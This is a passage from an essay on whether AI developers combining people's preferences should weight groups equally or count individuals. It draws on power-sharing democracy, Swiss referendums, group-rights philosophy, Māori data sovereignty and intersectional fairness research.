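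Lijphart's standard pattern therefore combines proportional influence with a limited veto. Some countries go further. Belgium's constitution requires equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister, although Dutch speakers are the majority. But these agreements usually came out of great tension or violence, when each side could make the country ungovernable. Equal shares may be a sensible way to secure peace without being a fair way to weigh people's preferences when nobody is threatening to fight.

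The obvious danger of a veto is deadlock. Wolff and Cordell's *Power sharing* lists eight classic cases of power sharing. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium had long periods of stability, but Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia did not. According to *Lijphart democracy in plural societies*, a summary of his earlier work, Lijphart expects groups to make concessions because they want to preserve the system that keeps the peace. He also found that democracies with broad coalitions did about as well overall as majoritarian ones on economic growth, inflation, unemployment and public order. This only partly answers the worry about deadlock, because he compared democracies that had lasted, which would leave out countries where power sharing collapsed.

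A deadlocked legislature leaves the existing law in place, but a new AI model has no existing behaviour to fall back on, so its developer has to choose a default. That choice determines which group benefits from having a veto. If one group wants the model to discuss a subject and the other doesn't, a default of refusing to answer favours the second group, which can then block any change.

Giving groups separate systems, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, would be a form of group autonomy and would avoid some of these conflicts.

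### Counting both people and cantons

Switzerland, which Lijphart (2012) treats as a prototype of consensus democracy, counts both people and groups when it amends its constitution. An amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the 23 votes held by the cantons, the states that make up the federation. In the cantonal count, a vote in Uri, which has fewer than 40,000 inhabitants, counts roughly forty times as much as a vote in Zurich. Ordinary laws need only a majority of voters.

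The two counts gave different results on 29 November 2020, in a vote on making Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. According to Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *A narrow defeat for Switzerland's referendum on corporate responsibility*, 50.7% of voters said yes, but the proposal failed because only 8.5 cantons approved it and 14.5 rejected it. JURIST's *Switzerland voters reject stricter corporate responsibility measures for protecting human rights, environment* (2020) reports that it was the first initiative in more than 60 years to win the popular vote and still fail.

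More often, the popular and cantonal counts agree. In June 2026, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to keep the country's population below ten million until 2050. SRF's *Initiative «Keine 10-Mio-Schweiz» scheitert am Ständemehr* put the no vote at about 55%, with at least 11.5 cantons against, enough to rule out a cantonal majority. The president of the party behind the initiative complained that the cities had erased the countryside. Losers can feel permanently outvoted even under a rule that gives small rural cantons extra weight.

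The double majority lets cantons block an amendment but not impose one, so it favours whatever is already in place. In the first example with groups of 80 and 20, version X had the higher average over people and version Y the higher average over groups. If a developer switched only when both averages improved, whichever version came first would stay. The rule can also make its own repeal harder. Constitutional Change's *Swiss votations on November 29, 2020* notes that the result revived talk of abolishing the double majority, which would itself require one.

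Counting cantons equally also does little for French speakers, Switzerland's largest linguistic minority. They are a little under a quarter of the population and form the majority in six cantons, about a quarter of the 23, so equal weights give them about the same share as a headcount would. Equal weights for groups help a minority only if it has a larger share of the groups than of the population.

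### Which minorities should have protection?

Critics of counter-majoritarian rules worry about minorities that govern everyone else. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes rules that protect the rights of individuals or of ethnic, linguistic and religious groups from rules that protect rural areas or already powerful bodies such as militaries. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) accepts that democracy needs some limits on majorities to protect rights, but objects to designs that let partisan minorities thwart or rule over electoral majorities.

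Equal group weights can lead to minority rule when there are more than two groups. Suppose there is one group of 80 people and four groups of five. The four small groups have 80% of the weight but only 20% of the people, so they can overrule the large group whenever they agree. With two groups, a defender of equal weights can correctly reply that equal influence isn't minority rule, because neither side wins more than half of the disputes.

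Equal influence also makes the average person lose more disputes when there are only two groups. If a minority of 20 people and a majority of 80 have 100 disputes, the average person loses 20 of them under majority rule, 32 if the minority wins a fifth, and 50 if it wins half. The increase comes from the majority losing more often, though these figures ignore how much each dispute matters.

Abizadeh would give extra weight only to persistent minorities defined by their position in a social structure, such as race, language or class. Libertarians or Bolsheviks don't qualify merely because their ideas are unpopular. Ingham and Kolodny argue that he has no good reason for this limit, because if being outnumbered deprives a racial minority of power, it should do the same to a political one. The limit also fails to exclude privileged groups. Class is a social position, so a small wealthy class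 that keeps losing votes on taxes would seem to qualify. Abizadeh's defenders could add that the group must be disadvantaged, but then the disadvantage would be the main justification for the extra weight.

Some minorities lose because they want to harm other people. If we reverse the numbers in Ingham and Kolodny's example, a million white supremacists lose every vote to two million opponents. They are as persistent a minority as the Black voters were, so a rule based only on group sizes and results would treat the two groups the same way. Protected rights distinguish the two cases because they limit what any group, including a majority, may do to others. A developer might decide, for example, that no number of votes can make a model demean people for their religion.

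A majority could write the list of rights to suit itself. One safeguard is to require much broader agreement to change basic rules than to make ordinary decisions, as the Swiss do. A developer could do this by requiring a large majority of people to agree, without giving groups equal weight.

Rights won't settle everyday disagreements, such as how much a model should say about a minority's history or which customs it should treat as normal. The complaint about always losing is strongest here, and proportional influence answers it by letting the minority win some of the time, preferably on the questions that matter most to it. This may require giving each member of the minority somewhat more than equal weight, as in Feffer and colleagues' model, but a group that already has its proportional share needs another argument to claim half the influence.

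## Do groups have interests that a count of members misses?

A group that already has influence in proportion to its size could still claim more if its members' individual interests don't cover everything at stake. For example, a language with 1,000 speakers might disappear unless they use it with their children, with one another and increasingly with their AI assistants. Adding up what each speaker gets from the language may seem to leave out part of what would be lost.

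People who think so may be making any of three claims:

- Belonging to a group shapes what a person wants.
- Some goods, such as a living language, are goods that people can enjoy only together.
- A group has interests of its own, in addition to its members' interests.

If group membership only shapes what people want, a developer has no reason to change anyone's weight. If some goods are shared, the developer may need to ask people different questions. Only the claim that groups have interests of their own seems to require counting groups, and even that claim doesn't support giving every group an equal vote.

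### What membership does to a person's wants

A deaf woman who grew up signing may want an assistant to treat sign language as a full language, not a medical aid. Her reward for the assistant's answers already reflects this preference, and the person-level rule counts people's preferences regardless of how they formed.

But a developer may not know which questions to ask her, and Young thinks groups can help with this. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young writes that "there is no collective entity, the group, apart from the individuals who compose it". Members of a group still stand in similar relations to other people, so they tend to notice similar things. In a later chapter of the same book, published in Portuguese as *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (2006), she distinguishes this shared *perspective* from interests and opinions. One of her examples is the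 *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper. Its opinion pages ranged from far-right libertarianism to far-left socialism, but its choice of events and questions expressed a recognizable African American perspective. In another example, several female aides accused Senator Robert Packwood of sexual harassment in 1992, and women in Congress who disagreed about his guilt jointly demanded that the Senate investigate.

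In Young's account, a perspective gives people starting points for reasoning but doesn't settle their conclusions. A reward is a conclusion about how good an answer is, so developers can't enter a perspective into the combining rule as a number. But it can affect which prompts they test and which harms they look for. A few members can contribute their group's perspective, however small the group is, though Young prefers a small committee to a single spokesperson because members' experiences differ.

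Her proposal for group representation fits this purpose. In *Social Movements and the Politics of Difference* (1990), a chapter of *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, she asks for public resources to help a group's members organize, and for procedures that require decision-makers to show they have considered the group's proposals. She also wants groups to be able to veto specific policies that affect them directly, such as land use on Indian reservations. Only oppressed or disadvantaged groups would get these powers, because privileged groups are already heard.

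Young doesn't think a group's representation should depend on its share of the population, or that all groups should have equal representation. She points out that proportional representation in American legislatures might leave American Indians with no seats. Giving women exactly half the seats might be more than they need for an effective voice, and could crowd out other groups. She later added that groups aren't entitled to special representation merely to express their culture or have others recognize it. A developer who followed her would consult some groups much more than in proportion to their size, but wouldn't give every group one vote.

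### Goods that people can enjoy only together

The legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls a shared good *participatory* if it is good for one person only when others enjoy it too, as with friendship, a team game or a lively party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, she contrasts such goods with clean air, which everyone in a town shares but each person breathes alone. Réaume thinks that a common language is partly participatory, and that if anyone has a right to a participatory good, a group does. Her reason, according to Goemans in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, is that one individual's interest doesn't weigh enough to justify a right to the core of the good.

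Counting individuals carelessly can miss participatory goods. Suppose ten bilingual people each get a reward of 0.5 for using the majority language with an assistant and with one another. Using their minority language instead gives each of them 0.9 if all ten use it, but gives 0.3 to someone who is the only one using it. If each expects the others to use the majority language, all ten will use it and get 0.5. A developer who infers rewards from these choices will conclude that the speakers prefer the majority language, although all ten would be better off if they switched together.

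The mistake is to observe each person's choice while holding the other nine people's behaviour fixed. Asking each person to compare the two situations as a whole would reveal the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. Standard comparison data rarely include such questions, because annotators judge one answer at a time. So a count of members can miss the value of a shared good, but that value still goes to the ten members.

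The philosopher Joseph Raz shows how a group can have a right on this basis. In his account, a collective right exists when three conditions are met. Some human interest must justify placing other people under a duty. People must have that interest as members of a group, and it must be an interest in a public good. And no single member's interest may be enough to justify the duty. The encyclopedia gives the example of a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest wouldn't oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the pedestrians' combined interests might. If so, they jointly hold a right that none of them holds alone, and this doesn't require assuming that the group has a welfare of its own.

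In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka argues that individual freedom depends on a shared culture, because people choose how to live from options that their culture provides and makes meaningful. Someone whose culture is collapsing therefore has less to choose from. A minority may have to spend time and money defending its culture, while a majority keeps its own without effort. Kymlicka concludes that minorities can be entitled to special rights that make up for this disadvantage. Such rights can belong to individual members rather than to the group as a unit. For example, each member of an Indigenous people can hold a right to fish in certain waters.

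Brian Barry objected in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that fair treatment usually means giving everyone the same rules and opportunities, and that a rule isn't unfair merely because people with certain beliefs find it harder to live with. This objection seems stronger against exemptions from general laws than against support for a language. As Kymlicka points out, a state can do without an official religion, but it has to conduct its business in some language. An AI model can likewise decline to recommend a religion, but it must answer in some language. Kymlicka's argument gives a developer a reason to put extra effort into minority languages, but not to give their speakers extra weight on unrelated questions, such as how cautious medical advice should be.

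Charles Taylor raises a different problem for counting members. In "The Politics of Recognition" (1992), he argues that people suffer real harm when others portray them in a demeaning way, partly because they may come to accept the portrayal. If he is right, their answers may be unreliable evidence of their interests. A woman who has learned to be ashamed of her dialect may rate an answer in standard English above one in her dialect. Giving her four times the weight would only make the standard English answer win by more. Young's proposal to help members organize seems more useful, because it would let them compare experiences before they answer.

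Taylor also defends Quebec's language policy, which aims to let today's French speakers use French and to ensure that there will be French speakers in future generations. The interests of people alive now or born later can explain some of that aim. Raz adds that outsiders may have an interest in a culture's survival. A person-level rule can include those interests, whereas extra weight for the group's members would leave them out.

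### Can a group lose when no member does?

Some writers go further and hold that groups matter apart from their members. Miodrag Jovanović calls this *value-collectivism* and applies it to national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups. Organized groups provide the clearest examples of interests that don't come from individuals. A football club that aims to win has an interest in dropping a weak player. As a member, the player shares that interest, even though he would personally rather play.

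Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organized groups can be agents if they form beliefs and goals, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. The resulting views can differ from those of the members. Suppose a council of three will license its recordings to a company only if this would help learners and the company is trustworthy. One member believes both, one believes only that it would help learners, and one believes only that the company is trustworthy. If the council takes a majority vote on each condition, both will pass, and it will grant a licence that two of its three members oppose.

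This shows that a group can have a view of its own, but not that it can be well or badly off. List and Pettit themselves accept normative individualism, which they extend to other sentient beings. They would give group agents only rights that benefit individuals, and fewer rights than people have, because powerful organizations can threaten individuals. Their test also selects the wrong groups for the argument about minorities, since Google counts as an agent because it has decision procedures, while the speakers of a language usually don't.

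In *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991), Michael Hartney argues that "collective interest" often just means individuals' interest in a collective good. He discusses Michael McDonald's example of a linguistic minority whose children would do better by assimilating, although this might end the language. Hartney asks whether the language community has an interest beyond the total interest of its members, or whether some members' interests conflict with that total. Suppose ten children would each gain 0.2 from assimilating and ninety other members would each lose 0.05. The members would gain 2 and lose 4.5 in total, so assimilation would leave them worse off overall, without counting any separate group interest.

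A separate group interest makes a difference only if something that harms the group benefits every member. Suppose all hundred speakers would be better off speaking another language, even counting everything their own means to them. Jovanović could say that something valuable is still lost. Hartney would say that only individual lives have ultimate value. He notes that a group can end because its members die or because they stop belonging, which are morally very different. It is hard to see why a hundred people should accept worse lives for the sake of a group that consists of them. If there is a loss here, it may be like the loss of a work of art, which we can have reason to preserve without giving it a vote.

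Even someone who sides with Jovanović shouldn't adopt the equal-group rule. If groups have interests of their own, a rule with p = 1 should add them to the interests of persons:

W = sum over people of r_i + sum over groups of b_g × R_g

Here r_i is a person's reward, R_g is how well things go for the group itself, and b_g is the importance of the group's interest compared with one person's. The equal-group rule leaves out R_g and averages the members' rewards, so it favours giving up the language when every member gains from doing so. Value-collectivism also doesn't imply that b_g is the same for every group.

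Chandran Kukathas and other critics also doubt that groups are stable enough to have interests in this sense. Ethnic and cultural groups change, contain smaller groups and belong to larger ones. Giving a group a right may help create the group, even though the group was supposed to have the right already.

### Counting the same interest twice

If a shared good matters because of its effect on people, the next step is to check whether their rewards already include that effect. Suppose 90 people speak only a majority language and 10 also speak a minority language. Version X of a model works slightly better in the majority language, while version Y also supports the minority one. Each of the 90 has a reward of 0.70 from X and 0.66 from Y. The rewards of the other 10 depend on what the developer asks them.

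| Question for the ten | Their rewards from X and Y | Person-level mean | Equal-group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version is more convenient? | 0.70 and 0.60 | X wins, 0.700 to 0.654 | X wins, 0.700 to 0.630 |
| Which is better for you, all things considered? | 0.40 and 0.90 | Y wins, 0.684 to 0.670 | Y wins, 0.780 to 0.550 |

If the developer asks only about convenience, giving the speakers extra weight makes the result worse for them, because it amplifies answers that leave out their language. If the developer asks about everything at stake, Y wins when each person counts equally, so in this example a better question removes the need for extra weight.

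Now suppose Y were much worse in the majority language and gave the 90 a reward of only 0.40. Choosing Y over X would lower their total reward by 27 points and raise the speakers' total by 5. The person-level rule chooses X by 0.67 to 0.45, but the equal-group rule still chooses Y, by 0.65 to 0.55. The speakers' rewards already include how much the language matters to them, and the equal-group rule also gives each speaker nine times the weight of each of the 90. If speakers get the extra weight because the language matters to them, the rule counts that reason twice.

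Better questions can also cause double counting. Each speaker's reward may include her pleasure that the other nine can use their language, which would count their benefit twice, once in their rewards and again in hers. Ronald Dworkin raised a similar worry about utilitarianism, which counts people's preferences about other people's lives along with their preferences about their own. A developer could reduce the problem by asking how a change would affect each person's own life, including her conversations and family relationships. This would still count her enjoyment of the shared language but exclude some of her general goodwill toward the other speakers.

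### Is a language with 1,000 speakers worth as much as one with a million?

Raz thinks numbers affect both whether a group has a right and how much weight that right has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is hard to deny for public services in a minority language, since providing them costs money and there may be several minorities. Réaume and others dislike deriving rights from sums of interests, because rights are supposed to protect people from being outweighed by larger numbers.

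An example shows why both sides have a point. A developer can improve a model in only one of two languages. One has a million speakers, who would each go from a reward of 0.8 to 0.805. The model barely works for the other language's 1,000 speakers, who would each go from 0.1 to 0.6. The total gain is 5,000 for the large language and 500 for the small one, so the person-level rule with p = 1 chooses the large one. That seems harsh, because a barely noticeable improvement for many people outweighs a very large one for far fewer.

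The person-level rule with p = −1 narrowly chooses the small language because its speakers are badly off and have a lot to gain. The result would change if that weren't so. The equal-group rule would choose the small language even if its speakers started at 0.8 and gained only 0.006 each, a total of 6 points against 5,000.

A speaker of the small language may well have more at stake than a speaker of the large one, especially if an assistant could affect whether children keep using the small language. If the two speakers have the same needs, their claims are equally strong, but a million such claims justify more spending than a thousand do.

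Some of a group's claims don't get stronger as it gains members. A company needs permission to use recordings of someone's grandmother whether her language has 1,000 speakers or a million. A small community can have as strong a claim as a large one against others taking its recordings, without having an equal claim to a developer's budget or to influence over a shared model.

### Who speaks for the group?

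If a developer asks a group's leaders what the group's interest is, those leaders can end up with the whole group's weight. In the first example, group B had 20 members and group A had 80. If three elders answer for all of B under the equal-group rule, each elder has a sixth of the total weight, about 27 times as much as a member of A, and the other 17 members of B have none.

Susan Moller Okin's essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1999) explains why this can hurt the people a group right is meant to help. Many cultures give men power over women, particularly at home, and the people who present a culture to outsiders are often older men. Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation about group rights. Kukathas relies more on members' freedom to leave. Okin replied that girls are often the least able to leave, because they may have less education than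 their brothers, marry early and lose their families if they go.

Kymlicka tries to limit the danger by distinguishing protections against outsiders from restrictions on a group's own members. He supports many protections and is reluctant to allow restrictions. According to *Group rights and shared interests*, Raz's kind of collective right has a similar limit, because members who hold a right jointly can hold it only against outsiders. A protection can still shift power inside a group if a few people decide how to use it.

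Critics of Okin's argument could answer that denying a group power leaves that power with someone else. According to the encyclopedia, the argument assumes that members are better off under the state's authority than under their own group's, which some writers question. With AI, the power may go to a technology company instead of the group's leaders. A developer can partly avoid choosing between the two by asking members individually and privately, and by consulting the group's institutions only about matters they are responsible for.

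### What Māori organizations have claimed

When OpenAI released the speech recognition tool Whisper in 2022, its training data included 1,381 hours of Māori among 680,000 hours of audio from the web, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. That is only 0.2% of the total, but more than the roughly 1,000 hours in the archive of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. Critics objected mainly that a company had collected the language without consent, rather than that Māori had too little influence on the model. They also feared losing control over how others would use and represent the language.

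Te Hiku instead built its own speech recognition, which is 92% accurate for Māori according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku uses only recordings contributed with full consent, and that the contributors keep ownership. A licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, restricts how others may use the tools and forbids using them for discrimination. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists "sovereignty & guardianship over platforms and data" among the aims. Te Hiku's later project, Papa Reo, is meant to let smaller Indigenous language communities build their own tools while keeping control of their data, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

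The developers of a Māori voice model made a similar choice. The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan discussed placing the model under the guardianship of three iwi, or tribes (Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa), rather than releasing it publicly. He said the iwi should be its guardians, not the university.

These claims are collective, and individual consent doesn't fully cover them. One Māori interviewee told The Spinoff that information about an extended family or tribe is "inherently collective" because many people hold it at once. If one cousin uploads the family's genealogy, she reveals facts about relatives who never agreed. An individualist can accept this as a reason to require more than one person's permission. Raz's account also fits, since the relatives may have a joint right against outsiders even if the family has no welfare of its own.

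The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) set out the broader demand. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Participants at a workshop in Botswana drafted the principles in November 2018, and the Alliance presents them as a response to an open data movement that encouraged sharing while ignoring differences in power. Under the principles, both whole peoples and individuals have a right to "free, prior, and informed consent" whenever someone gathers or uses Indigenous data. Recognizing both rights doesn't determine what should happen when a speaker wants to publish her own recordings and her tribe objects.

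These demands resemble Young's veto over policies that affect a group directly. None of them is for an equal vote on how a general-purpose model behaves, and such a vote would be a poor substitute for what Māori organizations want. If each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages had equal weight, Māori would have about 0.014% of the total, and a company could still use the recordings without asking. Even if Māori had a much larger share, other people would still vote on what to do with the recordings. Granting the demands would give a people strong control over its own recordings and knowledge, but would leave open how to count its members when everyone decides what a shared model should do.

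## Who decides the list of groups when people belong to several?

A developer who gives every group one vote needs a list that puts each person in exactly one group. But people have a region, a gender, an age, an ethnicity and often a religion, and the equal-group rule can lead to a different model depending on which of these the developer uses to define the groups.

Suppose 90 of 100 people belong to one religion and 10 to another. The same people live in two regions of 50, each with 45 members of the larger religion and 5 of the smaller. Version X of a model gives every member of the larger religion a reward of 0.8 and every member of the smaller one 0.3. Version Y gives them 0.6 and 0.7, respectively.

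| What gets an equal vote | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each religion | 0.55 | 0.65 | Y |
| Each region | 0.75 | 0.61 | X |
| Each religion within each region | 0.55 | 0.65 | Y |
| Each person | 0.75 | 0.61 | X |

Everyone's rewards are the same in all four rows, but whoever chooses the classification can choose the winner, because the classification determines each person's weight. If religions get equal votes, a member of the smaller religion has nine times the weight of a member of the larger one. If regions get equal votes, everyone has the same weight, because the regions are the same size.

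Averaging the results for several classifications doesn't solve this. The average for religion and region favours X, by 0.65 to 0.63. Adding an even split by gender widens X's lead, because averaging groups of equal size gives the same result as averaging everyone individually. If the developer adds first language instead, and each religion has its own language, Y wins by 0.637 to 0.617, because the religious division is now counted twice.

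### Salience, disadvantage and self-identification

One proposal is to use the categories that matter most to people. In an OECD chapter by Deere, Kanbur and Stewart, Frances Stewart says that anyone measuring inequality between groups must first choose how to classify people, and that the classification should reflect how people see themselves and others. Club membership may not matter much, but ethnicity is highly relevant in many African and Latin American countries. In the example, this test would probably favour religion over region.

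Stewart points out that the important identities differ between societies and change over time. For instance, race may matter less in South Africa than it used to. So a developer with users in a hundred countries is unlikely to find one list that suits them all. Using a category officially can also make it more important. Stewart warns that policies favouring particular groups can encourage people to identify more strongly with those groups.

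A poor choice of categories does less damage in Stewart's work than in a group vote, because she uses them to measure gaps between groups. An analyst unsure whether religion or region matters more can publish both figures, but a developer who gives groups votes has to act on one result.

Another proposal is to list only groups with a history of disadvantage. This gives a moral reason for including a group, and it leaves out small privileged groups. But everybody else still needs some weight, and a group's history doesn't determine how much.

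Disadvantage can also be hard to recognize. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, imagines a company that trains a hiring algorithm on the records of its past employees. Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities usually did well, while few Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did. The second group may need protection, or its poor record may be a coincidence. A developer could avoid this question by using only legally protected categories, but Kong replies that the law can be slow to recognize a form of discrimination. Legal protection for sexual orientation and gender identity, for example, is relatively new.

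The developer could instead let people say which group they belong to. This seems more respectful than guessing from their names or dialects, but people can choose only from the options on the form. Self-identification can also reward people who misreport their group. And it doesn't settle whether to group people by religion or region, because someone can sincerely identify with both.

### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

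Even a sensible list of single categories can miss people who belong to two of them. Crenshaw (1989) made this argument in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* about American employment law, which bans discrimination by race and by sex.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. When it laid off workers by seniority during a later recession, all the Black women hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The plaintiffs argued that the system continued the effects of past discrimination.

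The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women. General Motors had hired white women before 1964, so the court saw no sex discrimination. According to the law article *Intersectionality*, the court then said the women should join a race discrimination suit whose plaintiffs included Black men. This assumed that Black men and Black women had suffered the same discrimination. A company can hire white women and Black men while turning Black women away, and a court that looks at sex and race separately may not notice.

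Crenshaw coined the term *intersectionality* for this problem. She argued that the discrimination Black women face can be greater than the sum of the racism Black men face and the sexism white women face.

The same thing can happen when a developer averages rewards. Suppose a population has equal numbers of people in four intersectional groups, or cells, with these rewards:

| | Men | Women | Average |
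|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Black people, white people, men and women all average 0.6. A developer who applies inequality aversion to these averages gets 0.6 at every exponent, and even with max-min, although half the population has only 0.3. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues call such cases *fairness gerrymandering*. In their example, which Kong quotes, an algorithm gives a positive result only to Black men and white women.

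A person-level rule with p = −1 scores this model at 0.45, so a model that gave everybody 0.5 would score higher. The rule uses no information about race or gender.

Gaps rarely cancel out this neatly, and they didn't in the General Motors case, where white men had no corresponding loss. More often, broad averages show a gap but understate it. Kong cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial face recognition systems. The error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for Black women, but at most 12.0% for Black men, 7.1% for white women and 0.3% for white men. Suppose the four groups are the same size and their error rates are 30%, 5%, 5% and 0%, in the same order. The average is then 17.5% for both women and Black people. Both averages reveal a problem, but neither shows that most of the errors affect Black women.

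### A vote for every combination

Giving each intersectional group its own vote is feasible with four groups, but the number grows quickly as more attributes are recorded. If a developer records gender with 2 values, ethnicity with 6, age with 5, education with 4 and type of residence with 3, there are 720 groups. A sample of 1,000 people would have an average of about 1.4 people per group.

Even if all the cells were equally common in the population, about 180 would be empty by chance and about 250 would contain only one person. Someone alone in a cell would have five times the weight of someone who shares a cell with four others, purely because of who happened to be sampled.

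A larger sample would fill the empty cells, but the result would still depend on how the form divides people. Each of the six ethnic categories covers 120 of the 720 cells, or 16.7% of the votes. Splitting one category in two would give its members 240 of 840 cells, or 28.6% of the votes, even though they are no more numerous and no worse off than before.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) kept their list of groups short enough to fill every one in *Whose View of Safety?*, a study of how harmful different people find AI-generated images. They combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities into 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. Pooling the ratings without reweighting them gives the 30 groups roughly equal votes. At 23 people per group, 720 groups would require 16,560 people. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that two genders are a simplification, and say they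 chose them because they needed enough recruits for every combination. As a result, people of other genders had no group.

Their results do show that intersections can matter. They measured a group's cohesion by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. Black raters scored 1.39 at ages 18 to 27, 1.30 at 28 to 43, and 1.06 at 44 and over. A developer who uses "Black" as a single category would miss this difference. East Asian raters aged 44 and over scored 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. But cohesion is a poor basis for voting weight, since agreeing with one another doesn't entitle people to more influence.

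### What safety ratings show about small groups

Statisticians can study overlapping groups without having data for every combination. In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) analysed 101,286 judgments of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. The raters lived in the United States and India, and 60 to 104 of them judged each of 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

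Homan and colleagues used *multilevel models*. Such a model gives each rater a baseline tendency to call replies unsafe and each conversation a baseline level of danger:

tendency to say "unsafe" = common baseline + rater's baseline + conversation's baseline + effects of single traits + effects of combined traits

Among White raters, being a woman raised this tendency by an estimated 0.20 on the model's scale (95% range −0.17 to 0.59), though the true effect could be zero. The combination of ethnicity and gender lowered the tendency by 0.78 for East Asian women (−1.46 to −0.13) and raised it by 0.50 for South Asian women (−0.07 to 1.08). A developer who assumed that gender has the same effect in every ethnic group would miss these differences, although the evidence for South Asian women is less certain.

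Homan and colleagues found that including the combinations barely changed the models' predictive power. By one measure, the models with and without combinations both explained 60.4% of the variation in ratings. A model with only baselines for individual raters and conversations, and no demographic information, explained 58.8%. They caution that this measure doesn't show how well a model would predict new ratings. The measures that do show this improved slightly when the combinations were included. Still, most of the variation the models captured was between individual raters and between individual conversations, which is a reason to learn about individual raters where possible instead of relying on their categories.

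The smallest groups remain hard to study. Indigenous raters without education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the range was 0.79 to 15.71, so they could even be slightly less likely to do so. The study had only ten Indigenous raters. If the less educated ones got a full group vote, it would depend on a handful of people, and the researchers had already combined very different Indigenous peoples into one group.

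Some multilevel models deal with small cells by moving each cell's estimate towards the average of all cells. This should reduce the number of differences that appear by chance, but *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* warns that it requires assumptions that are likely to be false. It also undermines equal votes, because if a developer estimates a small group's preferences partly from other groups' answers, those answers partly determine the small group's vote.

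### Kong's dilemma

Kong argues that requiring fairness between intersectional groups creates a dilemma. If the requirement covers every possible combination, 30 yes-or-no traits produce more than a billion groups, and the division ends only when each group is a single person. If it covers only some combinations, someone has to choose them, and the choice looks arbitrary. Some researchers include only groups large enough for reliable statistics. Kong replies that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression the researchers want to detect.

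Kong criticizes fairness measures for algorithms, such as equal rates of loan approval, but the dilemma also applies to group votes. Dividing groups until only individuals remain is a less serious problem for voting. Kong objects that a fairness measure that only compares individuals no longer addresses bias against women of color in particular. When a developer combines people's values, however, ending with individuals means one vote per person, which is workable and has a moral argument behind it. The developer can still check how well the model serves women of color and fix any problems.

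Kong also thinks that dividing people into finer groups misunderstands intersectionality. Black women are oppressed because racism and sexism work together, not because they have two traits. Face recognition systems fail them partly because the training data contain few of their faces, which Kong attributes to biases among the people who collect the images and the lack of diversity at technology companies. Giving Black women a separate vote would do little to fix either problem.

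Kong also does not think that treating groups equally is always fair. If a philosophy department admits a third of its 30 white male applicants and a third of its three Black female applicants, it admits ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the existing imbalance. Kong would consider a higher admission rate for Black women. Like Young's proposals, this would help particular disadvantaged groups, not every group on a list.

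### Minimum standards for groups that overlap

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) focus on the statistics in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They count 2,592 groups formed by combining three yes-or-no traits, a gender variable with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. When a group has only one member in the data, a model's measured accuracy for it can only be 0% or 100%, which gives almost no information about how well the model works for such people.

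Kearns and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying each group's accuracy gap by its share of the population and requiring the result to stay below a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this sets a lower standard of protection for small groups. If the limit is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population can never fail the test, even if the model is wrong about every member. They propose a principle of *minimal justice*, under which a fairness standard shouldn't be lower for disadvantaged groups.

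The size adjustment also gives developers a bad incentive, because collecting more data from a poorly served group can make a model fail. Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.85 overall but 0.15 for one group. If that group supplies 1% of the data, the adjusted gap is 0.007 and the model passes. If the developer collects more of the group's data, raising its share to 20%, the adjusted gap is 0.14 and the same model fails.

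This objection doesn't count against the person-level rule, though that rule also gives small groups less total weight, because Himmelreich and colleagues are discussing how to check whether a model works for a group. A developer can make a model recognize Black women's faces accurately without overriding anyone else's preferences, but can't choose between X and Y without doing so.

They suggest requiring the same minimum accuracy for every group and allowing for uncertainty. If a model has measured accuracy m on n members of a group, they calculate the range

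m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

Suppose the minimum accuracy is 0.7 and the model is right about five of a group's ten members. The plausible range for its true accuracy on that group is 0.24 to 0.76. The model passes the paper's "optimist's" test because its true accuracy could be above 0.7, but it fails the "pessimist's" test until the evidence shows that its accuracy is above 0.7. The optimist's test could reward a developer for not collecting more data, although extra data generally improved the score in the paper's experiments.

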